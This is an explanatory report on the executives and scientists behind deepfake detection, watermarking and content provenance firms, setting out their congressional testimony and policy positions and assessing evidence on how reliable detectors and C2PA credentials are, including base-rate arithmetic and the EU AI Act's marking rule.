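# Leaders of deepfake detection and content provenance companies and their policy positions

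## Who the leaders are and what their companies sell

Deepfakes are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real, often by imitating a real person. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user applied it to videos that put the faces of famous women into pornography. A small industry now works to distinguish deepfakes from real media. Some firms sell detection software, which examines only the file itself and usually gives a probability that AI made or altered it. Others sell provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it changed, or watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pixels, sound or text that software can later read.

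US lawmakers consult the executives and scientists behind these products about what a deepfake law should require. Nearly all of them stand to gain from rules that favour one technique over another, so their evidence deserves close scrutiny, though this interest doesn't make them wrong. They disagree largely about what each technique can still establish after a file has been shared, and a single photograph is enough to show the differences.

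### One photograph, three techniques

A news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the cryptographically signed provenance data defined in the main open standard. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The camera first computes a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file does. C2PA (2025) calls this the hard binding. The camera then writes its assertions, such as that it created the image, joins them to the hash in a "claim", and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate authenticates the key, much as one does for a bank's website, and must trace back to an authority on C2PA's list. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash and test the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered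 the file since the camera signed it.

Next, a picture editor crops the photograph and removes a lamp post with an AI tool. If the editing program supports the standard, it creates a new credential that names the original as its "parent", records whether the original passed its checks, lists the edits, and has a new hash and signature. If the program does not support the standard, the old credential no longer matches the edited file. In this example, the program supports the standard. It also hides a watermark containing an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the credentials under that identifier in an online repository, which the standard allows but does not require.

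When a reader takes a screenshot of a signed image and posts it, the new file has nearly the same pixels but none of the signed data. Platforms also often remove this data unintentionally when they resize or recompress uploads.

When the software finds no credentials, provenance alone is little help in judging whether a photograph is genuine, because most genuine photographs never had any.

The watermark may still be in the screenshot, since it is part of the pixels. If so, software can read its identifier, fetch the stored credentials and show the camera's record and the editor's changes again. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US government's standards institute, notes that some watermarks encode only their own presence, which is enough to show that a given AI system produced the image. The reader's software also has to know which company's watermark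 to look for. *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led membership programme that promotes the credentials, proposes adding a second watermark, readable with open code, that identifies the first one's type for the browser. This has worked with browser extensions from Adobe and from Digimarc, a watermarking company. If no watermark survives, a repository can search for a stored image that closely resembles the screenshot, but such matches are approximate and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

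A detector can analyze the screenshot and return a score without support from the camera, the editor or the platform. It might flag the patch where the lamp post stood, or it might miss the edit because the edit is small and taking the screenshot disturbed the traces. It cannot identify who took the photograph or when. Even a correct result may not tell readers what they need to know, because an untouched photograph of a different crowd, posted with a false caption, should pass.

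A label differs from all three because it is a notice that people can see or hear, such as "altered with AI" under a post, and somebody has to decide to add it. A platform might base that decision on credentials, a watermark, a detector's score or the poster's own admission, so a label is only as reliable as the information used to make that decision.

C2PA openly states that even intact credentials show only that a record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a party on the trust list, not that it is true. A camera pointed at a good print of a deepfake will sign the picture like any other. NIST concludes that none of these techniques is a comprehensive solution alone.

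Detectors have a corresponding weakness, because they look for traces left by generating software and can fail when a new generator leaves new ones. In 2019 the Amsterdam start-up Deeptrace trained a neural network on large sets of deepfakes to pick out these traces in pixels, as its research head explained in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2019). Pindrop, which works on liveness detection (checking whether a voice or face in a call or recording comes from a live human), looks for comparable traces in speech. Biometric Update's *Business needs biometric protection from voice deepfakes, lawmakers want watermarks* gives the example of fricatives, sounds like "f" and "s", which some speech generators reproduce poorly. In Biometric Update's *Sensity AI gets EIC funding for forensics-focused deepfake detection models*, Deeptrace's successor, Sensity AI, described detectors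 on the market as "brittle" and in need of costly retraining whenever a new technique catches on. Sensity was introducing a product that it says avoids the problem, but its criticism applies to its own earlier work as well as to its competitors.

Experts who inspect media by eye are a weak fallback. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Hany Farid, perhaps the best-known digital forensics scientist, was doubting his own abilities.

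### The people and their posts

People in this field change jobs often, so the table gives the latest date each person is on record as holding their post. Only Patrini's post is confirmed for the second half of 2026, and any of the others may have changed by December.

| Leader | Post (latest date on record) | Organisation | Technique | Appearance before Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Colman | Co-founder and chief executive (2025) | Reality Defender | Detection | Testimony, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, April 2024 |
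| Hany Farid | Co-founder and chief science officer (2025); professor at Berkeley | GetReal Security, formerly GetReal Labs | Detection | Testimony, House, 2019; Senate Commerce subcommittee, November 2024 |
| Jeffrey McGregor | Chief executive (2025) | Truepic | Provenance | None found |
| Mounir Ibrahim | Chief communications officer (2024) | Truepic | Provenance | Testimony, House Oversight subcommittee, November 2023; Senate Commerce subcommittee, November 2024 |
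| Giorgio Patrini | Co-founder and chief executive (July 2026) | Sensity AI, formerly Deeptrace | Detection | None found |
| Vijay Balasubramaniyan | Co-founder and chief executive (2025) | Pindrop | Detection, including liveness detection, for voice | Testimony |
| Oren Etzioni | Founder; the organisation closed in January 2025 | TrueMedia.org | Detection, free of charge | None found |
| Rijul Gupta | Co-founder and chief executive (2024) | Deep Media | Detection | Testimony, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, April 2024 |
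| Zohaib Ahmed | Co-founder and chief executive (2025) | Resemble AI | Voice generation, with watermarks and detection | Testimony, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, April 2024 |
| Andrew Jenks | Chair (2024); employed by Microsoft | C2PA | Provenance standard; sells nothing | None found |
| Andy Parsons | Senior director, Content Authenticity Initiative (2024) | Adobe | Provenance | Written statement, Senate AI Insight Forum, November 2023 |
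| Kevin Guo | Co-founder and chief executive (2025) | Hive | Detection | None found |
| Ilke Demir | Formerly senior staff research scientist; present post unconfirmed | Intel (FakeCatcher) | Detection | None found |
| Michael Matias | Co-founder and chief executive (2025) | Clarity | Detection | None found |
| Riley McCormack | President and chief executive (2025) | Digimarc | Watermarks | Written statement, Senate AI Insight Forum, November 2023 |

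The last column includes both hearings and the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in the autumn of 2023. Witnesses at a hearing answer members' questions in public, while forum participants supplied written statements that nobody tested in open session.

Three of the detection leaders have had little known involvement in the policy debate. Guo's company, Hive, sells classifiers that websites plug into their moderation systems, and he has no known public position on any deepfake bill or on mandatory watermarks. Demir helped invent FakeCatcher. Unlike most detectors, it looks for the faint changes of colour that each heartbeat causes in a real face, and treats their absence or disorder as a sign of a fake. Matias's company, Clarity, sells detection for recorded media and live video calls. Neither Demir nor Matias has a known position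 on legislation.

### The 2019 count and the two men behind it

Patrini, a machine-learning researcher, founded Deeptrace in 2018. Henry Ajder, who had studied philosophy, ran its research. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and two colleagues, 2019), the source of the most quoted number in the field, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. The total had risen by 84% in about seven months, from 7,964 at their previous count in December 2018.

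The team gathered its data in June and July 2019. It found nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography through Google searches and forum links, and counted 13,254 videos there. It also searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular ordinary pornography sites and found 802 more videos on eight of them. It looked for non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion, and checked each video by hand. In total, 14,056 of the videos, or 96%, were pornographic, and about 620 were not.

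That last number is almost certainly too low. A YouTube search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only channels that published little else. It did not search Facebook, Twitter or private messages. The appendix also doesn't describe any check for the same video appearing on several sites. More fundamentally, the method finds videos whose hosts advertise them as deepfakes. Pornographic sites do this to draw visitors, but fraudsters and political forgers have strong reasons not to. So 96% is the pornographic share of openly advertised deepfake videos in mid-2019. It is good evidence that the visible trade was overwhelmingly sexual, but it tells us little about how common the hidden uses were.

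On the five dedicated sites that the team analysed in depth, every subject was a woman and 99% worked in entertainment. On the YouTube channels, 39% of subjects were women. But the team took names from video titles and looked up each person's sex, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database of notable people. That step would have excluded most private individuals. Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub in the same year that the team had come across several private individuals.

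In the report's political cases, by contrast, the harm came from the suspicion that a video was fake. Deeptrace advised on two videos, one of Gabon's president and one said to show a Malaysian minister, that opponents or supporters had dismissed as deepfakes. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in either. In Gabon, soldiers cited the president's odd appearance on film when they attempted a coup.

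Ajder used the 96% to argue that lawmakers were focusing on the wrong problem. He told Tech Times (2019) that people worried about politics and fraud and forgot that pornographic deepfakes were already harming many women. That article is now on the official website of a California Assembly district, where the company's figures appear beside news that the state had already banned both political and pornographic deepfakes, so the figures supported the bans only after the fact. *Defective by Design?*, a 2026 law review post by Baldocchi, still cites the 96% alongside a figure of 98% for 2023. The two figures come from separate counts, and the gap between them is too small to show a trend.

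Patrini has said less about law than about technology, and has no known position on a particular bill. In his foreword to the report, he called for "decisive action" and a range of countermeasures without naming a statute. In a pandemic-era interview, Kaptur's *10 questions to a founder*, he explained that his company usually got deepfakes removed by filing complaints of harassment, misuse of a person's image or breach of copyright. If sites ignored these complaints, it asked search engines to delist them. He also said there that no detector works in every scenario, and in I amsterdam's *Sensity deepfake detection* he doubted that the problem would ever be "solved completely". Sensity, which won €4.9 million in European Union funding in 2026, now sells to police, forensic laboratories and governments, and offers reports meant to serve as evidence.

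Ajder's views have changed. In 2019, while still at Deeptrace, he thought that existing laws, some of them amended, could deal with much of the harm. In *Henry Ajder* (Angler, 2021), he went further and called for states to prosecute people who share sexual deepfakes, or make them to share, so that victims need not bring their own lawsuits. He opposed banning the technology because the same code has harmless uses and copies spread anyway. Instead, he wanted app stores to remove malicious tools, and perhaps internet providers to block them, so that most people would never find them.

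By July 2025 he was praising a Danish bill to give people a copyright over their own likeness. He told NPR, in an interview carried by GBH (2025), that the bill recognised how easily anyone could now clone a face or voice. But he warned that in practice platforms could face a flood of takedown requests, some from people trying to remove legitimate content, and that the line around satire would be hard to draw for private individuals.

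Ajder no longer works for a detection company. *Henry Ajder*, his profile at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, lists Adobe, Meta and the British government among those he advises, so he too has clients with a stake in the rules. He still criticises AI developers by name. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced a wave of images that digitally undressed women, and its owner promised changes. Months later, in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Ajder said that Grok and X still fell short of other mainstream tools.

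## The case for detection, and for making platforms use it

Detection software works without the cooperation of the person who made a file, so it suits cases where that person may be dishonest. Ben Colman, chief executive of Reality Defender, based his case to Congress on this point. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 April 2024, he played three fake recordings of the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, declaring himself a diehard fan of the Red Sox, the Royals and the Yankees in turn, and asked the room which were real.

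The senators had in mind a call that thousands of New Hampshire voters had received that January, in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, testified beside Colman that investigators put the number of calls between 5,000 and 25,000. Turnout broke records anyway, and Scanlan thought a human impressionist could have done the same thing. But he worried about how easily someone with little technical experience had made the recording.

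### What Colman asked for

Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, reproduces Colman's argument, which starts from how fast fakes spread. In Taiwan and Slovenia, he told the senators, fakes aimed at elections reached millions of people almost at once, and the corrections took far longer to spread. He said that people shared a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon millions of times before a user-written note flagged it, and that it briefly wiped $100 billion off the stock market. If corrections always arrive late, the best moment to act is when someone uploads the file, and only the platform can act then.

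He therefore wanted a law making platforms responsible for finding and removing dangerous deepfakes, with penalties for their creators and for platforms that fail to stop their spread. In its written testimony, Reality Defender also complained that platforms only ask users to label their own AI content and do nothing to those who don't.

Colman told the senators that scanning for AI-made media would just add one more check to those platforms already run. He argued that YouTube checks uploads for violence, child abuse imagery and copyrighted songs because regulations require it to. The comparison has two weaknesses. US law requires platforms to report child abuse imagery they know about but not to search for it, and the large platforms scan by choice. Those scans also rely heavily on comparing uploads with stored fingerprints of known files, so a match is almost certainly correct, whereas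 a deepfake detector has to classify files that nobody has seen before.

Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, a fellow witness, described another limit of detection. Teenagers who make fake nude images of classmates share them on services such as WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption prevents the platform from scanning messages.

Colman was open about his commercial interest, saying he wanted regulations that would make platforms "use us". But under questioning he also described a much milder requirement, telling Senator Amy Klobuchar that the "bare minimum" was to let people know that something might be fake and let them decide whether to see it. He told another senator that other countries had begun with such notices, without blocking anything. Colman moved between compulsory warnings and compulsory removal, which are very different laws, without choosing one.

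### Why he distrusts watermarks

Blumenthal's plan for AI regulation relied partly on watermarks. Colman objected that watermarks work only if everyone follows the same rules, and a forger can choose open-source software that adds none. He argued that viewers would at best get a wrong watermark and a false sense of security, and at worst no watermark at all.

Colman had made the case at greater length in two company essays. *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking* argued that tools offering background information about an image leave the judgement to users, many of whom lack the skills for it. *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* responded to President Biden's order of October 2023, which called for federal guidance on watermarks. It cited University of Maryland research in which attackers removed watermarks from AI images and added them to human-made ones, so that real pictures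 were flagged as AI-generated. Colman also thought it unwise to let companies that profit from generating content design the tools for policing it, and urged the government to put its limited resources into detection.

This is a good argument against relying on watermarks alone, but a weaker one against having them, as the New Hampshire call shows. Blumenthal understood that its maker had used software from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning company that a law could regulate. Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, also on the panel, pointed out that many attackers write no code and use a website or a phone app. A watermark rule would catch some of these people. Determined forgers can attack detectors too, by altering a file until it passes.

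Colman's recent statements are more open to other methods. In *How to Win the War Against AI Slop*, written in early January as Grok's sexualised images spread on X, Colman (2026) blamed platforms that earn money from the engagement such material brings. He called the problem solvable and wanted detection to become as routine as spam filtering, but conceded that technology alone was "not a silver bullet". He named lawmakers among the partners he needs but did not repeat his call for a removal law.

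In February he again argued, this time to The Verge, that provenance cannot do the job alone. According to AI Foundation's *Does Big Tech Actually Care About Fighting AI Slop?* (2026), he said that relying entirely on labels or watermarks assumes that malicious content comes from only a few tools. The full article, reproduced in Digitpatrox's *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn’t be drowning*, also notes that Reality Defender, where he is chief executive, is a member of C2PA, the main provenance initiative.

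The detection business has also moved towards preventing corporate fraud. Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender* that the US accounting firm bought a minority stake in Reality Defender in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum. KPMG plans to build the software into its cyber and fraud-prevention services to check voices and video during live calls. That market does not depend on Congress requiring social media companies to buy detection software.

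### Pindrop's tests and its requests

Vijay Balasubramaniyan's company, Pindrop, had been selling to that market for years. It screens telephone calls for banks and insurers. In a statement to a Senate forum four months before Colman testified, Balasubramaniyan (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, set out five tests that a good detector should pass:

- It works in real time, since a delay of a few seconds can be enough for a fraudulent payment. A single second of call-centre audio contains 8,000 samples of the speaker's voice, which gives the software plenty to examine.
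- It scores a recording continuously, because a forger may change only a few words. Balasubramaniyan's example was a speech that Blumenthal had begun in his own voice before a clone took over, which Pindrop scored in three-second segments.
- It withstands noise, compression and deliberate attacks.
- It explains its decisions. Pindrop's product gives a probability and a reason code, which can include the generator it suspects.
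- It catches fakes from generators that it has never encountered.

The last test is the hardest, as Pindrop's own figures show. Balasubramaniyan reported accuracy of over 99% overall but 90% on speech from unfamiliar generators, which means the error rate rose at least tenfold. He did not describe the recordings used in either test, or say how many of the errors were missed fakes and how many were false alarms. The only result he gave from an outside competition was a 4.04% error rate at the 2019 ASVspoof challenge, which academic institutions organise. That result came from an older system, but it still illustrates that a company's headline figure depends on what it chose to test.

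His requests to Congress were milder than Colman's. He wanted NIST to create tests and certificates for detectors, and a pilot programme between government and industry. He wanted social media platforms to have to tag AI-made content, but not remove it. He also wanted incentives for phone carriers and other companies to offer liveness detection along with voice biometrics, which check whether a speaker is the right person. (In a well-known fake of Barack Obama, the comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice. A liveness check should flag the face, and biometrics would show that the voice was not Obama's.) Finally, he asked lawmakers to promote watermarks as necessary but not sufficient, since open-source tools can leave them out and noise, compression and lost data on a phone line can damage them.

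The request for NIST certification is the most useful of these, even though Pindrop presumably expected to pass. Without an outside test, lawmakers have to rely on each vendor's own accuracy claims. Ahmed said at the April hearing that Resemble's detector was 98% accurate, and Gupta called his company's error rates "very, very low" without giving a number.

Pindrop's later submissions have mostly sought adoption of its kind of product rather than rules for social media. In comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Pindrop (2025) asked the government to encourage real-time detection in critical infrastructure and to make liveness detection a standard in banking and telecommunications. It also backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on non-consensual intimate imagery. That December, in *A Smart Start*, its chief legal officer, Cerda (2025), praised a bill for punishing criminals without imposing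 a technical mandate on financial firms. The bill would double the maximum fine for AI-assisted fraud to $2 million. Pindrop's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026), a March letter to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, recommended that the agency use deepfake detection and voice authentication in its call centres. These positions are compatible, and they closely fit the company's interests, since banks are its customers and a federal agency could become one.

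### Gupta's market failure

At the April hearing, Gupta argued for regulation on economic grounds. He described deepfakes as a negative externality, meaning that, like pollution, they impose costs on people outside the transaction. In his view, the companies that make generators and the platforms that carry deepfakes earn money from them, while defrauded customers and misled voters bear the losses. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) called this "a clear market failure" and argued that good regulation would shift the cost back to the companies and let the industry grow safely.

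The diagnosis is plausible, and it explains why platforms might underinvest in detection even when it works. But economists usually pair such a diagnosis with a specific remedy, such as a tax, a fine or a right to sue. Gupta did not commit to one, though he warned against copying China's state-driven rules.

He wanted several technical methods used at once because no single one suffices, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. He listed metadata, invisible watermarks, a shared database of hashes of known fakes, and detection. He also proposed "poisoning", an invisible change to a photograph that makes an AI tool produce unusable output when someone tries to undress the person in it. Poisoning was his answer to the WhatsApp problem, because the protection stays in the picture when it is shared. He wanted the rules to cover both the makers of generators and the platforms.

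Gupta compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering the holes in the others. This works only if the holes are in different places. A screenshot can weaken several layers at once, so one easy step may be enough to get a fake through. Five methods are still better than one, but the advantage is smaller than the comparison implies.

### TrueMedia.org and its test of the detectors

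The best public evidence on how detectors perform came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that let people use them for free. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Washington and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, founded it in January 2024 because he feared a wave of fakes in that year's US election. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded it through his foundation. Users could submit a link to a suspicious post, and the service ran the file through several vendors' detectors and combined their results. It had analysed more than 60,000 items by January 2025, when Etzioni closed it and released its software as open source.

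Etzioni's views on regulation predate the project. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 article for the New York Times, he proposed that an AI system should obey the laws that bind its human operator, disclose that it is not human, and not share confidential information without the source's consent. His proposal is closer to a labelling rule than to a removal mandate. He also co-founded Vercept, a start-up that builds AI agents that operate a user's computer.

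TrueMedia.org's most lasting product may be the dataset *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues, including Etzioni, published in March 2025. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, collected from social media and from the service's users. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Earlier benchmarks had relied heavily on fakes that researchers made themselves, often with outdated generators.

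The team measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, enough to bring a near-perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The best were about 78% accurate on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio.

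These results probably understate how well detectors would do on ordinary uploads, because people submit files that already look suspicious. They are still a fair guide to contested cases, which are the ones a removal law would concern. None of the commercial detectors scored near the 98% or 99% that vendors had given the Senate.

Later tests had similar results. In March 2025 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea reported on 16 leading detectors and found none that could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector, trained on celebrities' faces, did much worse on other people's. *Fit for Purpose?*, a Purdue University study later that year, tested detectors on political deepfakes that had actually circulated. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, and simple alterations to a file could defeat them, especially with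 video. Vendors have since retrained their products and generators have improved, so the exact scores date quickly.

### A million uploads

When fakes are rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about many of the items it flags. Suppose people upload a million items to a platform, of which 10,000 (1%) are deepfakes and 990,000 are real. The table compares a detector that is right 99% of the time on both real and fake items with one that is right 90% of the time.

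| | 99% detector | 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes flagged | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Deepfakes missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real items flagged | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| Share of flags that are false | 50% | 92% |

Half of the better detector's flags are false. The other detector, which matches Pindrop's figure for unfamiliar generators, produces eleven false flags for every correct one. These results depend heavily on how common deepfakes are. If one upload in a thousand is fake, 91% of the better detector's flags are false, but if one in ten is fake, about 8% are.

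A law that made platforms remove everything a detector flagged would therefore take down at least as many real items as fake ones in the 1% case. To bring false flags down to 1% of all flags while catching 99% of the fakes, a detector could misjudge only about one real item in 10,000. The calculation also favors detectors, because it treats every AI-made file as a deepfake. Platforms carry huge amounts of harmless AI-made media. Colman wanted only the dangerous kind removed, but no detector can tell from the pixels whether a clip is satire.

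Colman gave the senators a partial answer. He said Reality Defender gives a probability, such as 95% or 62%, which a platform should treat as "just one signal among many" when deciding whether to block or flag something. Combining signals can greatly reduce wrongful removals. If a second check were as accurate as the 99% detector and made its mistakes independently, removing only what both had flagged would take down 9,801 deepfakes and 99 real items. The platform would miss 199 fakes instead of 100. But two detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check would have to be something different, such as the account's history or a human reviewer. Reviewers would face 19,800 flagged items per million uploads with the better detector and 108,000 with the less accurate one.

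This answer is hard to reconcile with the law he asked for. A platform that weighs many signals needs time and discretion, but Colman wanted urgent removal, with penalties for failure. If the penalties apply only to missed fakes, a platform can most easily avoid them by lowering its threshold and deleting more real posts. A mandate could reduce that pressure by also penalising wrongful removals, or by giving users a quick appeal. The warning that Colman called the bare minimum would need fewer of these safeguards, because a mistaken notice does less damage than a deletion. With the 90% detector, though, about 99,000 genuine posts in every million would still carry one.

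## The case for provenance and watermarking, and whether to mandate them

When a detector flags a genuine picture as fake, the photographer can do little to prove it is real unless she recorded its origin from the start. Truepic sells tools for keeping such records. Its main advocate in Washington is Mounir Ibrahim, a former US diplomat who says his work on conflicts, including a posting in Damascus, showed him how urgently governments need to verify footage.

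### Truepic's case

In his written statement to Schumer's forum, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ibrahim (2023) argued that media now passes through so many devices, editors and platforms that each must be able to read what the last one recorded and add to it. He thought a company's private watermark could not make this possible. Nobody else can read the mark if the company keeps its decoder secret, but forgers can use the decoder to add or remove marks if the company publishes it. Signed credentials avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot create one. The open second watermark that Adobe and Digimarc have tried makes it easier for others to read marks, but does not address forgery or removal.

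Ibrahim's best example came from Ukraine, where an anti-corruption group used a secure camera app from Truepic and Microsoft to document damage at more than 600 cultural heritage sites. The photographers wanted people to believe their images, and prosecutors had a reason to check them. The group says prosecutors opened at least ten investigations using the images.

Truepic's commercial customers are in a similar position. In his Senate testimony a year later, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Ibrahim (2024) named insurers such as USAA, which use credentials to verify claims. He also named the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, which use them to check that the businesses buying credit reports are real. An insurer can require claimants to use a particular app, so a photograph without credentials is suspicious. Nobody can require that of everyone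 on the internet, so success in insurance is weak evidence that credentials would work on social media.

Provenance also does little about some of the harms Ibrahim described to the senators. He cited fake videos of school leaders in New York and Maryland making offensive remarks, and a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. A school leader can't produce credentials for a speech he never gave, and teenagers who pass around a fake nude may already know it is fake. Ibrahim did not present credentials as a complete answer. He told the senators that nobody should treat them as "stamps of blind trust", and in 2023 he had compared them to nutrition labels, which inform shoppers without choosing for them.

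He asked Congress to fund public education and research, hold more hearings, and consider recommendations that a Senate working group and NIST had already made. In 2023 he had also suggested that the government attach credentials to its own communications. He did not ask for a mandate on either occasion.

Truepic isn't against mandates, though. A month before the testimony, in *The critical role of interoperable content transparency and provenance in AI policy*, Ibrahim (2024) called California's AB 3211 "thoughtful" and a model for later laws. The bill, which would have required marking, had stalled in the legislature. He worried mainly that lawmakers who use "watermarking" as a catch-all term might write proprietary systems into law. The year before, Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, told Hendrix (2023), in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic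 Media*, that AI companies were willing to mark their output but that social networks might need "legislative pressure" before they displayed the marks.

Together, these statements show fairly clearly that Truepic wants AI companies to mark what they generate, platforms to keep and show the marks, and an open standard to connect them. It wants people who take real photographs to choose whether to attach credentials, and Ibrahim said in 2023 that credentials should not be the default for genuine pictures.

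The policy suits Truepic's business. McGregor told Hendrix that every piece of content generated on the internet should carry a signature, at "fractions of a penny" per certificate. At that price, Truepic needs to sell an enormous number of certificates. By November 2024 it was supplying the certificates behind OpenAI's image credentials and had worked with Qualcomm to build signing into phone chips. A law requiring signed metadata would enlarge that market, although an open standard would also let competitors in.

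### Who speaks for the standard

C2PA grew out of two earlier projects, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led to combat disinformation in news. In 2024 Truepic sat on C2PA's steering committee alongside Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. At the time, Andrew Jenks of Microsoft chaired C2PA and Andy Parsons of Adobe ran the Content Authenticity Initiative. Several of these companies also sell image generators whose output the standard is supposed to mark.

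C2PA's power comes mainly from its trust list, which determines whose signatures software treats as trusted. Software can still confirm that a signature from an unlisted source is mathematically valid. C2PA runs the list through a conformance programme, open to any certificate authority that meets its rules and signs a legal agreement. As lawmakers rely more on the standard, a place on this private list will increasingly function as a public licence.

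C2PA describes its goal as "global, opt-in" adoption, but some of its leading members have backed mandates. *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support* (Waters, 2024) reported that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, which would have covered everything from harmless memes to deepfakes. The two positions are compatible if adoption is optional for photographers but mandatory for AI companies, which is roughly the distinction Ibrahim made.

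### Ahmed's plan for election audio

Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, which generates synthetic voices and sells a watermark for them, asked for much more at the April 2024 hearing that Iyer transcribed. He proposed watermarking all election audio, including advertisements, campaign messages and candidates' public statements. He also wanted a public database where voters could look up AI-made election content, and a programme to certify watermarking tools. He told the senators that if someone trains a voice model on recordings with Resemble's watermark, the watermark carries over into the model's output and reveals where the training data came from.

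The plan would watermark genuine speech as well as synthetic speech. If every official recording carried a watermark, a clip without one would not be official. But many important political recordings are unofficial. A reporter's phone or a guest at a private dinner may capture remarks a candidate wanted kept private, and the candidate could then cite the missing watermark to dismiss a true recording. The database has a similar gap, since whoever made the fake Biden call is very unlikely to have registered it. Certification is the soundest of the three requests and resembles Pindrop's call for NIST to certify detectors. It would also help buyers compare Resemble's watermark with its rivals'.

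### What survives an upload

Ibrahim acknowledged in 2023 that most social media platforms stripped data from the files people posted. In an October 2024 essay, he claimed that the standard keeps metadata intact as files move between platforms. A month later he told the Senate that credentials are "easily lost" on platforms that do not support them, and the evidence favours this later statement. Fritz (2026) completed *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* for the European Commission in October 2025, and found that many platforms still removed metadata to save space or protect privacy. A credential often takes up more than 10 kilobytes, sometimes more than the picture itself. As TechInformed noted, C2PA concedes in its explainer that people can remove the metadata.

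Many files are never marked in the first place. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed and C2PA-style labelling in 18%, as cited in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026).

In their own experiment, Nemecek and colleagues produced AI-generated images whose watermark identified them as synthetic while their valid credentials described only human editing. Both marks passed their separate checks because neither check looks at the other mark and the standard let the signer omit the AI origin. The contradiction survived compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot. The team then tested a procedure that compares the two marks, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

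The team got that perfect score on images it had built to fit its categories, using one generator and one watermark. The researchers also signed the files with their own certificates, so software that enforced C2PA's trust list should have reported an unknown signer. Even so, a platform that can read both marks should compare them before displaying either. This check is easy to add, and the researchers knew of no deployed system that did it.

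Fritz also found the standard complicated, criticised its design process as closed to public review, and argued that it accepts expired or even revoked certificates. C2PA had already disputed part of this in a September 2025 paper. It explained that a trusted time-stamp can show that a certificate was valid at signing, and that without one the credential becomes invalid when the certificate expires. Its answer on revoked certificates is weaker, because it only recommends that signing software record whether a certificate is still good.

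The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) examined a different risk, that the records will reveal too much. Credentials can include where someone took a picture and, through an add-on, the person's verified identity. The standard lets people redact some of this, but C2PA's own assessment of potential harms says that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could misuse the system. The Forum also warned that companies could override the opt-in design when they build products, and that missing credentials can count against a file. Leaving credentials off protects someone filming police abuse, but it may make her video less believable. The Forum finished its research in mid-2025 and did not assess the conformance programme, which opened that June.

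### Europe's marking rule

The EU and California adopted mandates despite these problems. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form that others can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

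The Act does not name a technique. The Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, let a provider use one or more methods if the result meets the four requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary but stricter. Its signatories must use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). This requirement follows from the evidence on uploads, and it gives Truepic and Digimarc, which sell the two different techniques, a stake in the same rule.

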